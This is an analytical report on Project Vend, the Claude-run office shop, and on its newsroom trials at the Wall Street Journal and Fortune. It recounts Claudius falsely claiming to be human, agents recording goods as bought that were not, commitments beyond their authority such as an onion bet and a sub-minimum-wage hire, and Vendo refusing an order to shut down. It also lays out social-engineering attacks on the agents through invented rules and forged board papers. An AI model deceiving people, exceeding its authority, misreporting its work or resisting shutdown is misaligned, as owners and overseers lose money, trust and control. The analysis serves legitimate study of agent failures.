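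Of 23 models tested on one session of 9,643 agent steps, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real work than after the filler. Typically, a model that would normally say it had no preferences named a favourite language instead. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Its size depended heavily on which model did the scoring, and the combined results from two of the scoring models showed no drift.

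When Ding and colleagues asked the models directly what they were, the answers stayed close to the top of the scale after both real work and filler. Long agent work changed the models' tone and the preferences they expressed, but it did not lead them to claim to be people. These models were newer than Claudius's, and they were writing code instead of arguing with a contractor. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that weeks of work alone made Claudius lose track of being an AI.

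### An owner with a home office

The system prompt offers a better explanation of what Claudius claimed. It described Claudius as an owner with a name, an email address and a "home office". In most of the text a model learns from, someone with all of these is a person, who phones contractors, signs contracts and may wear a blazer. Petersson said that Andon Labs had also deliberately chosen a human-sounding name, and gave the agent the surname Sonnet.

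But the same prompt told Claudius that it was a digital agent and needed humans for physical work. A professional role also doesn't usually make a model claim to be human. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, because models typically played them while still identifying themselves as AI. Claudius, too, had played the owner for more than two weeks with no reported claim to be human, so the prompt can explain the kind of person Claudius claimed to be, but not why it made the claim when it did.

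Anthropic also raised the possibility that its own deceptions may have played a part. Claudius had discovered that its supposed email was really Slack. The disguise probably contributed to the quarrel. Backlund said he wrote briefly because he was on Slack, where short messages are normal. Claudius complained of rudeness, and the messages would have looked rude to an agent that took them for business emails. But the disguise, too, was a permanent feature of the shop, and it doesn't explain why Claudius claimed to have a body.

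### Each invention required the next

The sequence of events best fits the explanation that Claudius's false statements built on one another. A language model continues the text in front of it, including its own earlier statements. When Backlund denied the telephone call and the existence of a main office, Claudius could have admitted the mistake or invented something to support its story. It claimed to have visited in person, which only someone with a body could do. Its later promise to deliver the orders by hand was consistent with that claim.

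The claim could reach customers because a single agent handled all the conversations in the first phase. Its argument with Backlund could be in the same record as a request for a tungsten cube. Petersson similarly said that the idea of being human began in the chat with Backlund and trickled into the others.

The recovery fits as well. The notes of the invented meeting added to the record that Claudius had only been made to believe it was a person, so it could drop the claim without contradicting anything it had said. Petersson guessed that the notes happened to contain the right words to neutralise the earlier text. Ding and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, because a single scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, including a reminder that the model was an AI, returned nearly all the models they tested to their usual tone. Other inserted text sometimes worked as well, so the effect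 may have been a general reset. In the simulation, one Gemini model had recovered while telling a story about itself. In the shop's second phase, two agents amplified each other's messages overnight until they were writing about "eternal transcendence".

This explanation doesn't show why only the story of Sarah grew. Claudius also invented the Venmo account and the friend from the snack conference, but neither led it to claim a body. The Sarah story may have grown because Backlund kept contradicting it. Hindsight also makes it easy to see each event as leading to the next.

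### How much one episode can establish

This one episode proves that Claude Sonnet 3.7, running a shop with these instructions and tools, could claim for more than a day to be human and keep insisting on it when people corrected it. Nobody had designed a test to provoke this, so it is an experimental finding only in the broad sense that Anthropic had set up the shop partly to encounter surprises. The known harm was slight, consisting of confusion, some discomfort and delivery promises that Claudius couldn't keep. If Claudius had had a working email tool, Anthropic's security staff would also have had to deal with a series of false alarms.

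One episode in five weeks is weak evidence of how often such episodes happen. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one episode in about 40 trials of that length to five or six in every trial. Anthropic's December report describes no repeat, but by then the shop had newer models, different instructions and better tools, so the lack of a second episode doesn't show which change helped, or whether any was needed.

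The episode also cannot establish the cause, because the owner's prompt, the disguised Slack channel, the long record and the quarrel were all present at once. Researchers could separate their effects by restoring Claudius's record from the afternoon of 31 March and running it many times, changing one feature each time. For example, they could remove the home office in some runs or have Backlund write longer messages in others. Ding and colleagues similarly copied sessions and questioned the copies. Neither of Anthropic's reports on the shop describes such a test.

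## The second phase, 2025: better tools, an AI chief executive and a profit

Anthropic kept adjusting the shop through 2025 and acknowledged that no clear line separates the first phase from the second. It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and it revised Claudius's instructions in light of the spring's mistakes. Claudius named the business "Vendings and Stuff".

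### New tools and a compulsory check

Several of the new tools gave Claudius information it had previously lacked or failed to look up. It got the customer database that Anthropic had proposed in June, which also covered suppliers, deliveries and orders. Its stock list now always showed what it had paid for each item. In the first phase it could only search the web, but now it could also use a browser to read prices and delivery terms on sellers' websites, and do longer research to compare suppliers. It could set itself reminders, collect feedback through online forms, and use payment links to take a customer's money before placing an order.

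Anthropic also required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. In the spring, Claudius had tended to answer immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date.

Andon Labs also changed how Claudius handled conversations. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent with ten Slack threads open had to jump between unrelated orders whenever a message came in, so its service was poor. In the new version, several branches of the agent ran in parallel, each handling its own thread. They shared some memory, so customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper. This may also have made a repeat of 1 April less likely, because a quarrel in one thread was no longer mixed in with everyone else's orders.

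Anthropic also opened machines in New York and London, where employees had felt left out, and added a second one in San Francisco. A larger installation with shelves and drawers replaced the small fridge. Andon Labs designed it for the unusual special orders that customers kept placing.

Anthropic still did not train a model to be a shopkeeper, and it added no new defences against manipulation, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen messages for suspicious content. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so it had to go to a human before every purchase. This gave humans control over the shop's spending, but Claudius could still commit the shop to a price, a refund or a contract in a chat message. The worst mistakes of the second phase were commitments of this kind.

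### Seymour Cash and Clothius

In the first phase, one employee told Claudius that he was Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and got a discount code for his followers. When a customer bought something expensive and mentioned the code, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube, and other employees began claiming to be influencers too. The story comes from Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*.

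Anthropic and Andon Labs responded by giving Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash, who became chief executive. Petersson said they instructed Cash to be as capitalistic as possible and always put profit first. Claudius still dealt with customers, while Cash looked after the long-term health of the business. Cash set goals, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel set up for the agents. Logan Graham of Anthropic told CBS News that the two would negotiate until they agreed on a price to offer the employee.

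A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise, which had become one of the most common requests. It had tools to put an image on a T-shirt, a hat or a pair of socks and order the item.

One of Cash's messages to Claudius shows how it managed. It praised the day's revenue of $408.75 as 208 per cent of target, which implies a target of about $197. It then gave the goal for the third quarter as $15,000 in revenue, the amount so far as $2,649.20, or 17.7 per cent, and the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The percentage is right, but the gap is not:

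$15,000.00 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80

Cash understated the gap by $63.55. It may have mixed figures from two moments, since the gap it gave would be correct if revenue were $2,712.75. The error did no harm, but tracking the numbers was Cash's main job, and a spreadsheet would have done the subtraction correctly.

The target was also doubtful because it was for revenue, which a shop can raise by selling tungsten below cost. As a safeguard, the same message banned any price with a margin under 50 per cent, so an item bought for $5 had to sell for $10 or more. Cash also required its own approval for every financial decision.

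### A modest profit

Weeks at a loss largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results from March to December, which shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October. A speaker in Anthropic's video says the second part of the experiment made "a modest amount of money" but gives no figure.

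The profit should be treated with some caution. Anthropic combined the results of all its locations, so the chart cannot show whether New York or London made money separately. In its written account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the profit is net of the model's running costs or Andon Labs' labour. It does say the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. In November, a month into the profitable run, Graham told CBS News that Claudius had lost "quite a bit of money". That is compatible with the chart if he meant the total since spring.

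Merchandise did well. The most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding, with a margin of more than 40 per cent. Hats with the shop's own name on them sold at a loss of 50 per cent, and Anthropic wasn't sure why they were so cheap. If that figure is a margin on the selling price, a hat that sold for $10 had cost the shop $15. Clothius even made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, which became much easier after people at Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes themselves.

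Customers' complaints also changed. One employee asked on Slack why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet. Anthropic said that the compulsory checks tended to raise prices and lengthen waits, and considered the higher prices and longer waits more realistic.

### What the chief executive did to discounts

After Cash took over, Claudius gave about 80 per cent fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A discount gives up part of an item's price, while a refund gives up all of it. Suppose that in some period before Cash's arrival the shop gave 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10, at a total cost of $300. With 80 per cent fewer discounts and three times as many refunds, the cost becomes:

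20 × $2 + 30 × $10 = $340

These amounts are invented, and Anthropic did not publish the real ones. They show that the shop could have cut its discounts by 80 per cent and still given away more money than before.

Cash also approved most of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently. It refused more than a hundred, but approved about eight for every one it refused, or roughly 89 per cent. That implies more than 800 approvals.

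At that rate, Cash's refusals probably don't explain the fall in discounts. If Claudius had proposed as many discounts as before and Cash had turned down 11 per cent of them, the number granted would have fallen by only 11 per cent. The rate covers requests for every kind of leniency, so Cash may have refused discounts more often than other favours. Otherwise, Claudius must have been proposing far fewer discounts. Having to ask Cash may have been one reason, but Anthropic also credited better instructions and noted that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals.

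Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive, Cash. The dates fit that view, because Cash was already setting targets for the third quarter, which in a calendar year ends in September, and the unbroken run of profits began only in October. A speaker in the company's video gives a more favourable account of Cash, saying that the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and the agents' underlying design changed. These changes happened so close together that their order doesn't show how much Cash contributed.

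### A boss with the same blind spots

Cash began as a tough manager that watched the margins, but Backlund said it softened. Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After enough messages, the two held the same view of whatever they were discussing.

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model. A speaker in the video said that having Claude as both chief executive and store manager was "just too similar". The two had different instructions, but the same training had shaped how both responded to a sympathetic story. A second opinion is useful when the second judge makes different mistakes from the first. If Claudius thinks a hard-luck story justifies a refund, another copy of the same model will probably agree, so its approval adds little.

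Petersson suggested a second reason. When two of these models talk to each other for hours, their context windows fill with each other's messages instead of outside information. He suspects that both then drift back to being the helpful assistants they were trained to be.

Research on shared errors supports the general point. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often. When one model marked another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, and so overrated models weaker than itself. The study tested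 different models on exam questions. Two agents running on the same model would presumably share even more of their mistakes when deciding about refunds, though nobody has measured this in the shop.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy groups of agents, lists this problem as "model monoculture". The warning covers agents that share a base model, a training heritage or a prompt, and Cash and Claudius shared the first two.

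Giving the boss a different model, the obvious remedy, may help less than one would hope. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested groups of agents built from different models and found that they still tended to behave alike. Rank alone doesn't seem to do much either. According to *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), Anthropic later reported experiments in which telling agents they were part of a hierarchy changed little.

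### Why checklists worked better than pressure

Anthropic counted the compulsory checks among its most effective changes. It said it had rediscovered that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures and checklists give a business an institutional memory that keeps employees from repeating common mistakes.

The finding makes sense given how the shop lost money on tungsten cubes. Claudius doesn't learn what the cubes cost from a boss pressing it to make a profit, and a boss running on the same model doesn't know either. A rule that Claudius must look up the price before answering gives it information that neither agent had. The rule also applies in every conversation, even when the customer is persuasive. The finding still rests on the organisers' judgement, because they did not run the same shop with and without the checks.

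Anthropic thought Clothius succeeded because it had its own work, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. Cash, by contrast, spent much of its time reconsidering decisions Claudius had already considered.

Cash's job later changed in the same direction. By the time of the Latent Space interview in 2026, the agents were running on a newer Sonnet model. Backlund said that Cash now handled new projects, such as a mystery box it wanted to sell, while Claudius took the daily requests and had become better at not quoting too low. Cash once told Claudius not to buy something because Cash would buy it itself, but Claudius was already at the checkout and did not read the message until the order had gone through. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had ignored its orders and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. By then the agents could complete purchases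 on Amazon through a browser, so humans no longer made every payment, as the old rule had required.

### The onion contract

Anthropic acknowledged that its agents still needed a great deal of human support in the second phase, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers. The best-known case began when a product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions.

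Cash was delighted. It found two wholesalers, one of which charged $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at the midpoint of $0.65, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was higher than $0.65, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. At a market price of $0.80, the shop would owe:

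($0.80 − $0.65) × 400 = $60

If the price of onions fell to $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60. The shop would never handle any onions, so the deal was a bet on their price. The shop charged no fee and set no limit on its losses. If the price had doubled to $1.30, the shop would have owed $260, more than it lost in its first month.

Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Cash apologised for its "initial overreach" and cancelled the plan.

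The employee's objection was sensible, but the law is narrower than Anthropic's description of it. The U.S. Code's *prohibition against dealings in motion picture box office receipts or onion futures* (2024) forbids contracts for future delivery of onions made "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade", meaning an organised exchange, and sets a maximum fine of $5,000. Two parties agreeing on Slack are not trading on an exchange. Federal commodities law separately requires futures contracts to go through an exchange, so a private one may still be illegal under that rule rather than the onion ban.

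In incident terms, this was a near miss. Cash had drafted the terms, and the shop would have agreed to them if a colleague who happened to know about an obscure law had not also happened to be reading the thread and intervened. Cash followed the new procedure by researching the price, but no step required anyone to ask whether the deal was legal or why a snack shop should bet on vegetable prices.

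### The security guard

A member of Anthropic's education team told Claudius that they had seen several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first asked what the thieves had taken so that it could message them and demand payment, although it had no way of knowing who they were. It then asked the person who reported the thefts to become its security officer and began negotiating a wage, offering $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

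Another employee told Claudius that it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius backed off and said that the appointment would need the chief executive's approval anyway. That approval would have been a weak safeguard, given how often Cash approved Claudius's other requests. Nobody took the job, so this too was a near miss. The candidate already worked at Anthropic, and the same offer to a stranger who needed the money would have been more serious.

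### The elected chief executive

Cash almost didn't become chief executive. The organisers asked Claudius to hold a vote among the employees on a name for the new agent. According to Petersson, one participant proposed "Jimmy Apples" and persuaded Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had agreed that every Apple employee supported the name. Claudius credited the proposal with 164,000 votes and called the result revolutionary for democracy.

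An employee named Mihir suggested calling the chief executive "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for the name, and Claudius accepted the claim. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir himself had won the post.

Accounts differ on how his term ended. Anthropic writes that the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Cash, the agent they had already chosen. Petersson remembers the human chief executive resigning the next day. Both could be true if the overseers asked him to resign. The Decoder reports that Claudius stripped Cash of control, but this is probably wrong, since the vote was meant to choose a name for an agent that had not yet started work.

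One of the podcast's hosts compared the trick to privilege escalation, the computer-security term for gaining powers that a system should not allow. The comparison fits because a person with no authority over the shop acquired the top position when Claudius accepted claims about votes that it could not check. Claudius acted on this deception, whereas the onion contract and the security job went no further than proposals. It was an incident in that something went wrong in use, though no account reports any harm beyond confusion. An ordinary polling form that counted one vote per employee would have prevented it.

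### Nights of "eternal transcendence"

The strangest failure occurred in conversations between Cash and Claudius, with no customer involved. The organisers sometimes woke to find that the two had been messaging each other all night. The conversations began with business and ended in capital letters, with Cash announcing "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and Claudius confirming it as the pinnacle of achievement. In one exchange, they celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of work, $527 plus an "infinite pipeline", and a presence on four continents, although the shop had machines on only two.

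The agents sent other messages like these. Andon Labs once sorted all the agents' messages by similarity of meaning and had a language model label the groups. The model gave one group labels such as religious, existential and transcendent.

Anthropic compared the exchanges to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had described when it released the Claude 4 models. When two copies of Claude talk freely for long enough, they tend to drift towards gratitude, spirituality and emojis. The shop's design made this more likely, because the reporting channel let two copies of one model talk at night, when few customers were writing. Each enthusiastic message led to a more enthusiastic reply, and nothing outside the conversation brought either agent back to shop business. Petersson's explanation of the chief executive's leniency applies here too.

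Nobody intervened at the time. The organisers found the messages in the morning and eventually curbed the habit with firmer instructions. The known harm was the computing the agents used up, and Backlund called it "a bit annoying". A procedure could have limited the damage here too, such as closing the channel after a set number of messages without a new order.

Employees went on testing the shop in smaller ways. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price to resell them, and others persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji. But after many months the attempts became less frequent, as an AI shopkeeper became an ordinary part of the office. Anthropic wanted outside testers who were still keen to break Claudius, so it handed the shopkeeper over to the newsroom of the Wall Street Journal.

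## Journalists test the agents: the Wall Street Journal in 2025 and Fortune in 2026

Anthropic invited the Wall Street Journal's staff to be the first outsiders to try the newer version of its shopkeeper, Claudius. Joanna Stern, the newspaper's technology columnist, agreed in mid-November 2025, and Claudius ran a vending machine in the newsroom for three weeks. Stern's article, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), appeared on 18 December, the same day as Anthropic's report on the second phase.

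### A cabinet on the honour system

Andon Labs built the software and the machine, which was a cabinet with a large fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern relied on her colleagues' honesty and on a security camera she fixed to the top. She also received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged their contents. Claudius learned of a sale only when the customer tapped the item on the screen. If someone took a can without tapping, the stock record was wrong and Claudius had no way to detect it.

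Claudius started with $1,000 and an instruction to make a profit. Journalists asked for goods on Slack, and Claudius searched the web, compared the options and decided what to stock. It also set the prices, which appeared on the touch screen without anyone's approval.

Anthropic had the journalists test the setups from both phases of Project Vend. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Stern had to approve every purchase. The second ran on Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as chief executive, and Claudius could place orders of up to $80 each on its own. The shopkeeper in Anthropic's own offices had less freedom, because it still had to go to a human before buying anything. Stern mentions no limit on the number of orders, and twelve $80 orders would have spent $960 of the starting balance.

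### A week with the first version

At first only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and Claudius was strict with them. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". It turned down cigarettes because selling them requires a licence and buyers must be above a certain age, and it had concerns about selling underwear in an office.

Stern then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, convinced Claudius over several hours and more than 140 messages that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour event the following Monday at which everything in the machine would be free. It described the event as market research that would reveal supply and demand without price signals, although giving products away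 reveals very little about what customers would pay.

The giveaway was supposed to be temporary, but Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, got Claudius to extend it. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, though no such rule existed, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius then set every price to zero.

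Around the same time, Claudius bought a PlayStation 5, a live betta fish and several bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. Someone had persuaded it to buy the console for "marketing purposes". Claudius gave all of these away. At various points in the trial, it also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, cigarettes and underwear, two of which it had turned down at the start.

One morning Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius said it had left there for her. In the spring, the same model had promised to deliver orders in person. The newsroom claim was much smaller, and Stern doesn't describe Claudius defending it or insisting that it was human. But the incident shows that Sonnet 3.7 could invent physical actions in a different office, within days and without a quarrel with a contractor.

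### The loss, and who approved the purchases

The Wall Street Journal reported that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first version's run, but the headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. Both figures could be right if Claudius lost slightly more than its starting balance and the newspaper then got a refund for the PlayStation, which Stern returned. A console of that kind costs about $500, so a refund would have brought the loss down to the hundreds. If the balance had instead fallen to $1,000 below zero, the total loss would have been over $2,000, far above the headline's figure even after a refund.

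In the first version, Stern had to approve every purchase herself, and her account places the console, the fish and the wine in that version. She writes that Claudius "approved" them, but unless she waived her own rule, a human signed off on these orders, the most absurd of the trial. Under the second version's $80 limit, the console would still have needed human approval.

Claudius showed poor judgement, since a snack shop has no use for a games console that it then gives away. But a human could have refused each purchase, so the purchases don't show what happens when an AI escapes human control. Stern had good reason to approve them, because she was writing about the agent's decisions and refusing the silliest ones would have spoiled the test. In most businesses, the person approving purchases would care more about the money. Even so, an approver who is curious, busy or amused offers little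 protection.

The approval rule also covered only half of the shop's decisions. Claudius needed Stern's permission to spend $3 on crisps, but it could change prices without permission and so give away the entire stock. Checkout software that refused any price below cost would have stopped both giveaways, whatever Claudius concluded about its origins or the company's rules.

### A chief executive and a forged board

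After a week, Andon Labs and Anthropic switched the newsroom to the second version. Stern could read the private channel in which Claudius and Cash discussed the business. Cash wrote that it had stopped the free promotion and was waiting for sales. For a while this worked, and Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special orders.

Long came back with a PDF purporting to show that the shop was a Delaware-registered public-benefit corporation, a type of company whose founding papers commit it to a social purpose as well as profit. In the PDF, that purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also wrote minutes of a board meeting that never took place and listed people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

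Claudius recognised the trick. It told Cash that Long had posted what appeared to be fabricated minutes, and called them a fraudulent attempt to usurp Cash's authority. Cash also responded sensibly. It told Claudius to ignore the minutes unless one of four named colleagues confirmed the meeting on the record, and to denounce them publicly as a fabrication if Long couldn't get that confirmation. Cash said it would remain in charge until someone proved otherwise.

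Then the two agents kept talking about it, and Cash accepted the board's decision. Everything was free again.

Stern doesn't say whether any of the four colleagues confirmed the meeting. If one did, the agents followed their own procedure and the procedure was bad. Cash treated the four as board members and may have taken their names from the forged minutes, since the only board in the story was the one Long had invented. Stern was one of the four, and another was called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had already got the prices set to zero by inventing a rule. All four were customers who stood to get free snacks if they verified the minutes. Andon Labs, which ran the shop's software, did not stand to gain from free snacks and would have been a much better place to check.

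If nobody confirmed the meeting, the agents dropped a correct conclusion that they had written down. They had already detected the fraud, so they needed help keeping to their decision, not better fraud detection. The second agent, Cash, was supposed to provide that help. Cash held firm at first, but it ran on the same kind of model as Claudius and changed its mind when the two discussed the matter, much as it had softened over customers' hard-luck stories at Anthropic.

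### Why the attacks worked

Security specialists call this kind of attack social engineering, which means using persuasion, false authority or forged documents to get someone to do something they shouldn't, without breaking into a computer. Long and Barry used only the chat channel that every customer had.

The journalists changed the facts from which Claudius worked out what a good shopkeeper should do, without persuading it that losing money was good. Long gave it a different history, Barry gave it a rule to obey, and the board papers gave the business a new purpose and removed the executive who might have objected. Claudius could then give everything away and still describe itself as doing its job, with the free-for-all as research and the PlayStation as marketing. An instruction to make a profit does little to prevent this, because the agent has to interpret the instruction using facts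 that its customers supply.

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius might have unravelled because its context window filled up with instructions, conversations and history, making it easier for the model to lose track of its goals and limits. That is plausible for the 140-message conversation, but filling the window did not by itself stop the agents in Vending-Bench from selling. When Stern opened the newsroom channel, Claudius had more text to read and, at the same time, faced many more people who were trying to trick it.

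More attempts alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent gives in to one attempt in a hundred and never gets any weaker. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With five attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 5 per cent. With 70 attempts, one for each journalist, it is about 51 per cent, and with 140 it is about 76 per cent. One success is enough because the touch screen shows everyone the same price. Claudius would therefore seem weaker in a newsroom than with a handful of users, even if its defences had stayed the same.

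The real attempts were not independent, because Long could see how Claudius answered and adjust her next message. That would make a long conversation more dangerous than the formula suggests. The full-window explanation implies that a shorter or better organised record would help, whereas the repeated-attempts explanation calls for limits that no message can change, such as a minimum price in the checkout software.

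Graham, of Anthropic's red team, also told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the models Anthropic offers ordinary users. The reporters therefore showed how a less protected shopkeeping agent behaves, and their success rate would not necessarily carry over to a commercial product with more guardrails.

### Fortune's buyer for a conference

About six months later, the business magazine Fortune tried an Andon Labs agent called Vendo while preparing for its COO Summit, a conference for chief operating officers in Scottsdale, Arizona, on 1 June 2026. Vendo had to obtain essential items for attendees, and about 25 Fortune editors and reporters sent it requests. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) describes Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude but does not name the model's version. Neither that page nor Lichtenberg's article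 gives Vendo's budget or says which purchases a human had to approve.

The journalists immediately began trying to break Vendo. It refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor then had Claude write a letter on what looked like the conference hotel's letterhead. The letter named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo refused again. Petersson, who discussed the trial on stage, said he was "quite relieved".

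Some of these refusals were for legal goods, including marijuana, which is legal in Arizona, and edible insects, an unusual snack. Lichtenberg doesn't give Vendo's reasons, though it may have refused the insects because they weren't essential for a conference. Refusing every odd request would make an agent hard to trick but not very useful to a shop. Claudius made some of its better sales by finding odd things that people wanted.

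A Fortune employee also asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control to a human, but it refused. Petersson paused, then speculated with a smile about what it would mean if an AI had an instinct for self-preservation.

A more ordinary explanation is that the request to give up control looked much like the ones Vendo had just been turning down from colleagues who claimed powers they didn't have. An agent that resigns whenever a customer asks would be easy to disable. Cash lost its authority in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom because it accepted such a demand.

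Whether Vendo's refusal was a fault depends on whether the employee had the authority to stop it. Fortune was running the machine for its own event, so the employee may have had more authority than a customer in an office shop. It would be a serious weakness if the person responsible for the machine could not have stopped it through the chat. Lichtenberg doesn't report that anyone from Andon Labs gave the same order, or say whether the company kept a separate way to switch Vendo off. One refusal is little evidence of a wish to survive without the agent's reasoning or a test of whose order it would accept.

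Vendo's main trouble was the workload. When dozens of requests arrived together, it lost track of several orders. It also recorded items in its notes as obtained when it had not bought them. It hurriedly ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time.

The false notes were worse than the forgotten orders, because an agent checking its list can find a forgotten order but has no reason to recheck an item marked as bought. The mistake resembles the false beliefs about deliveries that began most collapses in Vending-Bench. Here, Vendo or a person must have caught it in time for the last-minute buying, though Lichtenberg doesn't say which.

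Petersson explained that the agent is very good with a single task but "gets a bit overwhelmed" when people ask for a hundred things in parallel. Andon Labs had already run into this problem at Anthropic and had split Claudius into parallel branches, one for each conversation. It is unclear whether Vendo used the same design. Separate branches can keep conversations from getting mixed up, but they still need one accurate list of what the business has bought. A purchasing tool could maintain that list automatically, marking an item as bought only when a supplier confirms the order, so that the agent could not write a false entry.

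In the same conversation, Petersson said of the machine in Anthropic's office, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Vendo's failure doesn't disprove this, since Anthropic's machine had been running for a year and had no conference to supply. But Vendo was working for only about 25 people, and a human assistant could easily keep a list of their requests. The failure was a near miss in an ordinary job, with a real deadline and people waiting for the goods. The employees' tricks may have added to the workload, but nobody had to deceive Vendo for it to fail.

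### Comparing the trials

| | Wall Street Journal, first version | Wall Street Journal, second version | Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an AI chief executive | Claude, version not published |
| Users | A handful, then nearly 70 | The same newsroom | About 25 |
| Money | $1,000 to start | No separate figure published | Not published |
| Autonomy | Set prices freely; a human approved purchases | Set prices freely; orders up to $80 without approval | Chose and ordered goods; approval rule not published |
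| Attacks | Long persuasion, an invented rule | Forged company papers and board minutes | Requests for banned goods, a forged letter, an order to shut down |
| Outcome | All prices at zero; more than $1,000 in the red | Recovery, then all goods free again | Attacks failed; orders lost, then filled at the last minute |

The newer models were probably harder to fool, but the trials can't show by how much, because so much else changed with the model. The apparently steady progress from left to right in the table, from an agent that believed an invented rule to one that rejected a forged letter, may partly reflect those other changes.

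The forgeries supported different kinds of request. Long used forged papers to tell a shop to stop charging for snacks, which is harmless in itself and may even seem kind. The editor at Fortune used one to make a request for a gun look official, and Vendo had reason to refuse that anyway. Developers train models to refuse dangerous and illegal requests, and even the Claudius of spring 2025 refused to supply methamphetamine while it was giving away discounts. Vendo's refusal to supply a gun is therefore weak evidence that it would have refused to give away snacks. The fairest comparison would have been to show Vendo the board minutes and ask it to set its prices to zero.

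The attackers also put in different amounts of effort. Long had hours to spend on her first attempt and a week's experience before her second. Lichtenberg describes only one forged letter. Even an agent that accepted half of all such letters would have a 50% chance of rejecting any one of them.

Even within the Wall Street Journal trial, the two versions can't be compared fairly. The second version took over a business that had been giving its goods away, and its customers had already learned how to manipulate the agent. But it also had a better model, better tools and a second agent to check its decisions. Nobody gave the first version Long's fake board papers, so it is unknown whether it would even have noticed that they were fake.

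Anthropic's own shop is a more telling comparison. During the same weeks, Sonnet 4.5 was running machines in Anthropic's offices with much the same tools and the same chief executive as in the newsroom, and the business as a whole rarely had a losing week. The newsroom shop ended up making everything free. It was also new, small and allowed to place some of its own orders, so this isn't a controlled comparison either. But the most obvious difference is the customers. Anthropic's employees had become less eager to trick Claudius, and the shop's profits may have depended on that.

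### Red teaming or a disaster

Anthropic presented the newsroom trial as an extension of its red teaming, in "an adversarial environment we didn't control". Graham told Stern the journalists were the most eloquent red teamers he had ever seen. He saw each failure as something to fix, said earlier models would have done far worse, and expected a model like Claudius to make people a lot of money one day. Stern thought the trial had been a complete disaster and concluded that such agents were still inadequate and easily distracted.

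Graham and Stern disagreed more about what to measure than about the facts. Graham compared Claudius with earlier models, and he has some support, since the second version recovered and recognized the forged minutes. Stern asked whether the agent could do the job. It could not, because it gave away its stock even after recognizing the fraud. Anthropic came close to her position in its own report, writing that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remained wide.

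Other journalists mostly agreed with Stern. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), an introduction to a radio interview with her, concluded that nobody should rush to hire an AI for the job. Wilkins, writing for Futurism, called the trial a catastrophe by every possible metric and the idea of an AI that makes people money a fantasy. That goes too far. The customers were trying to make the shop fail, so profit was a poor measure of the trial, and the same kind of agent was making a modest profit elsewhere with less determined customers.

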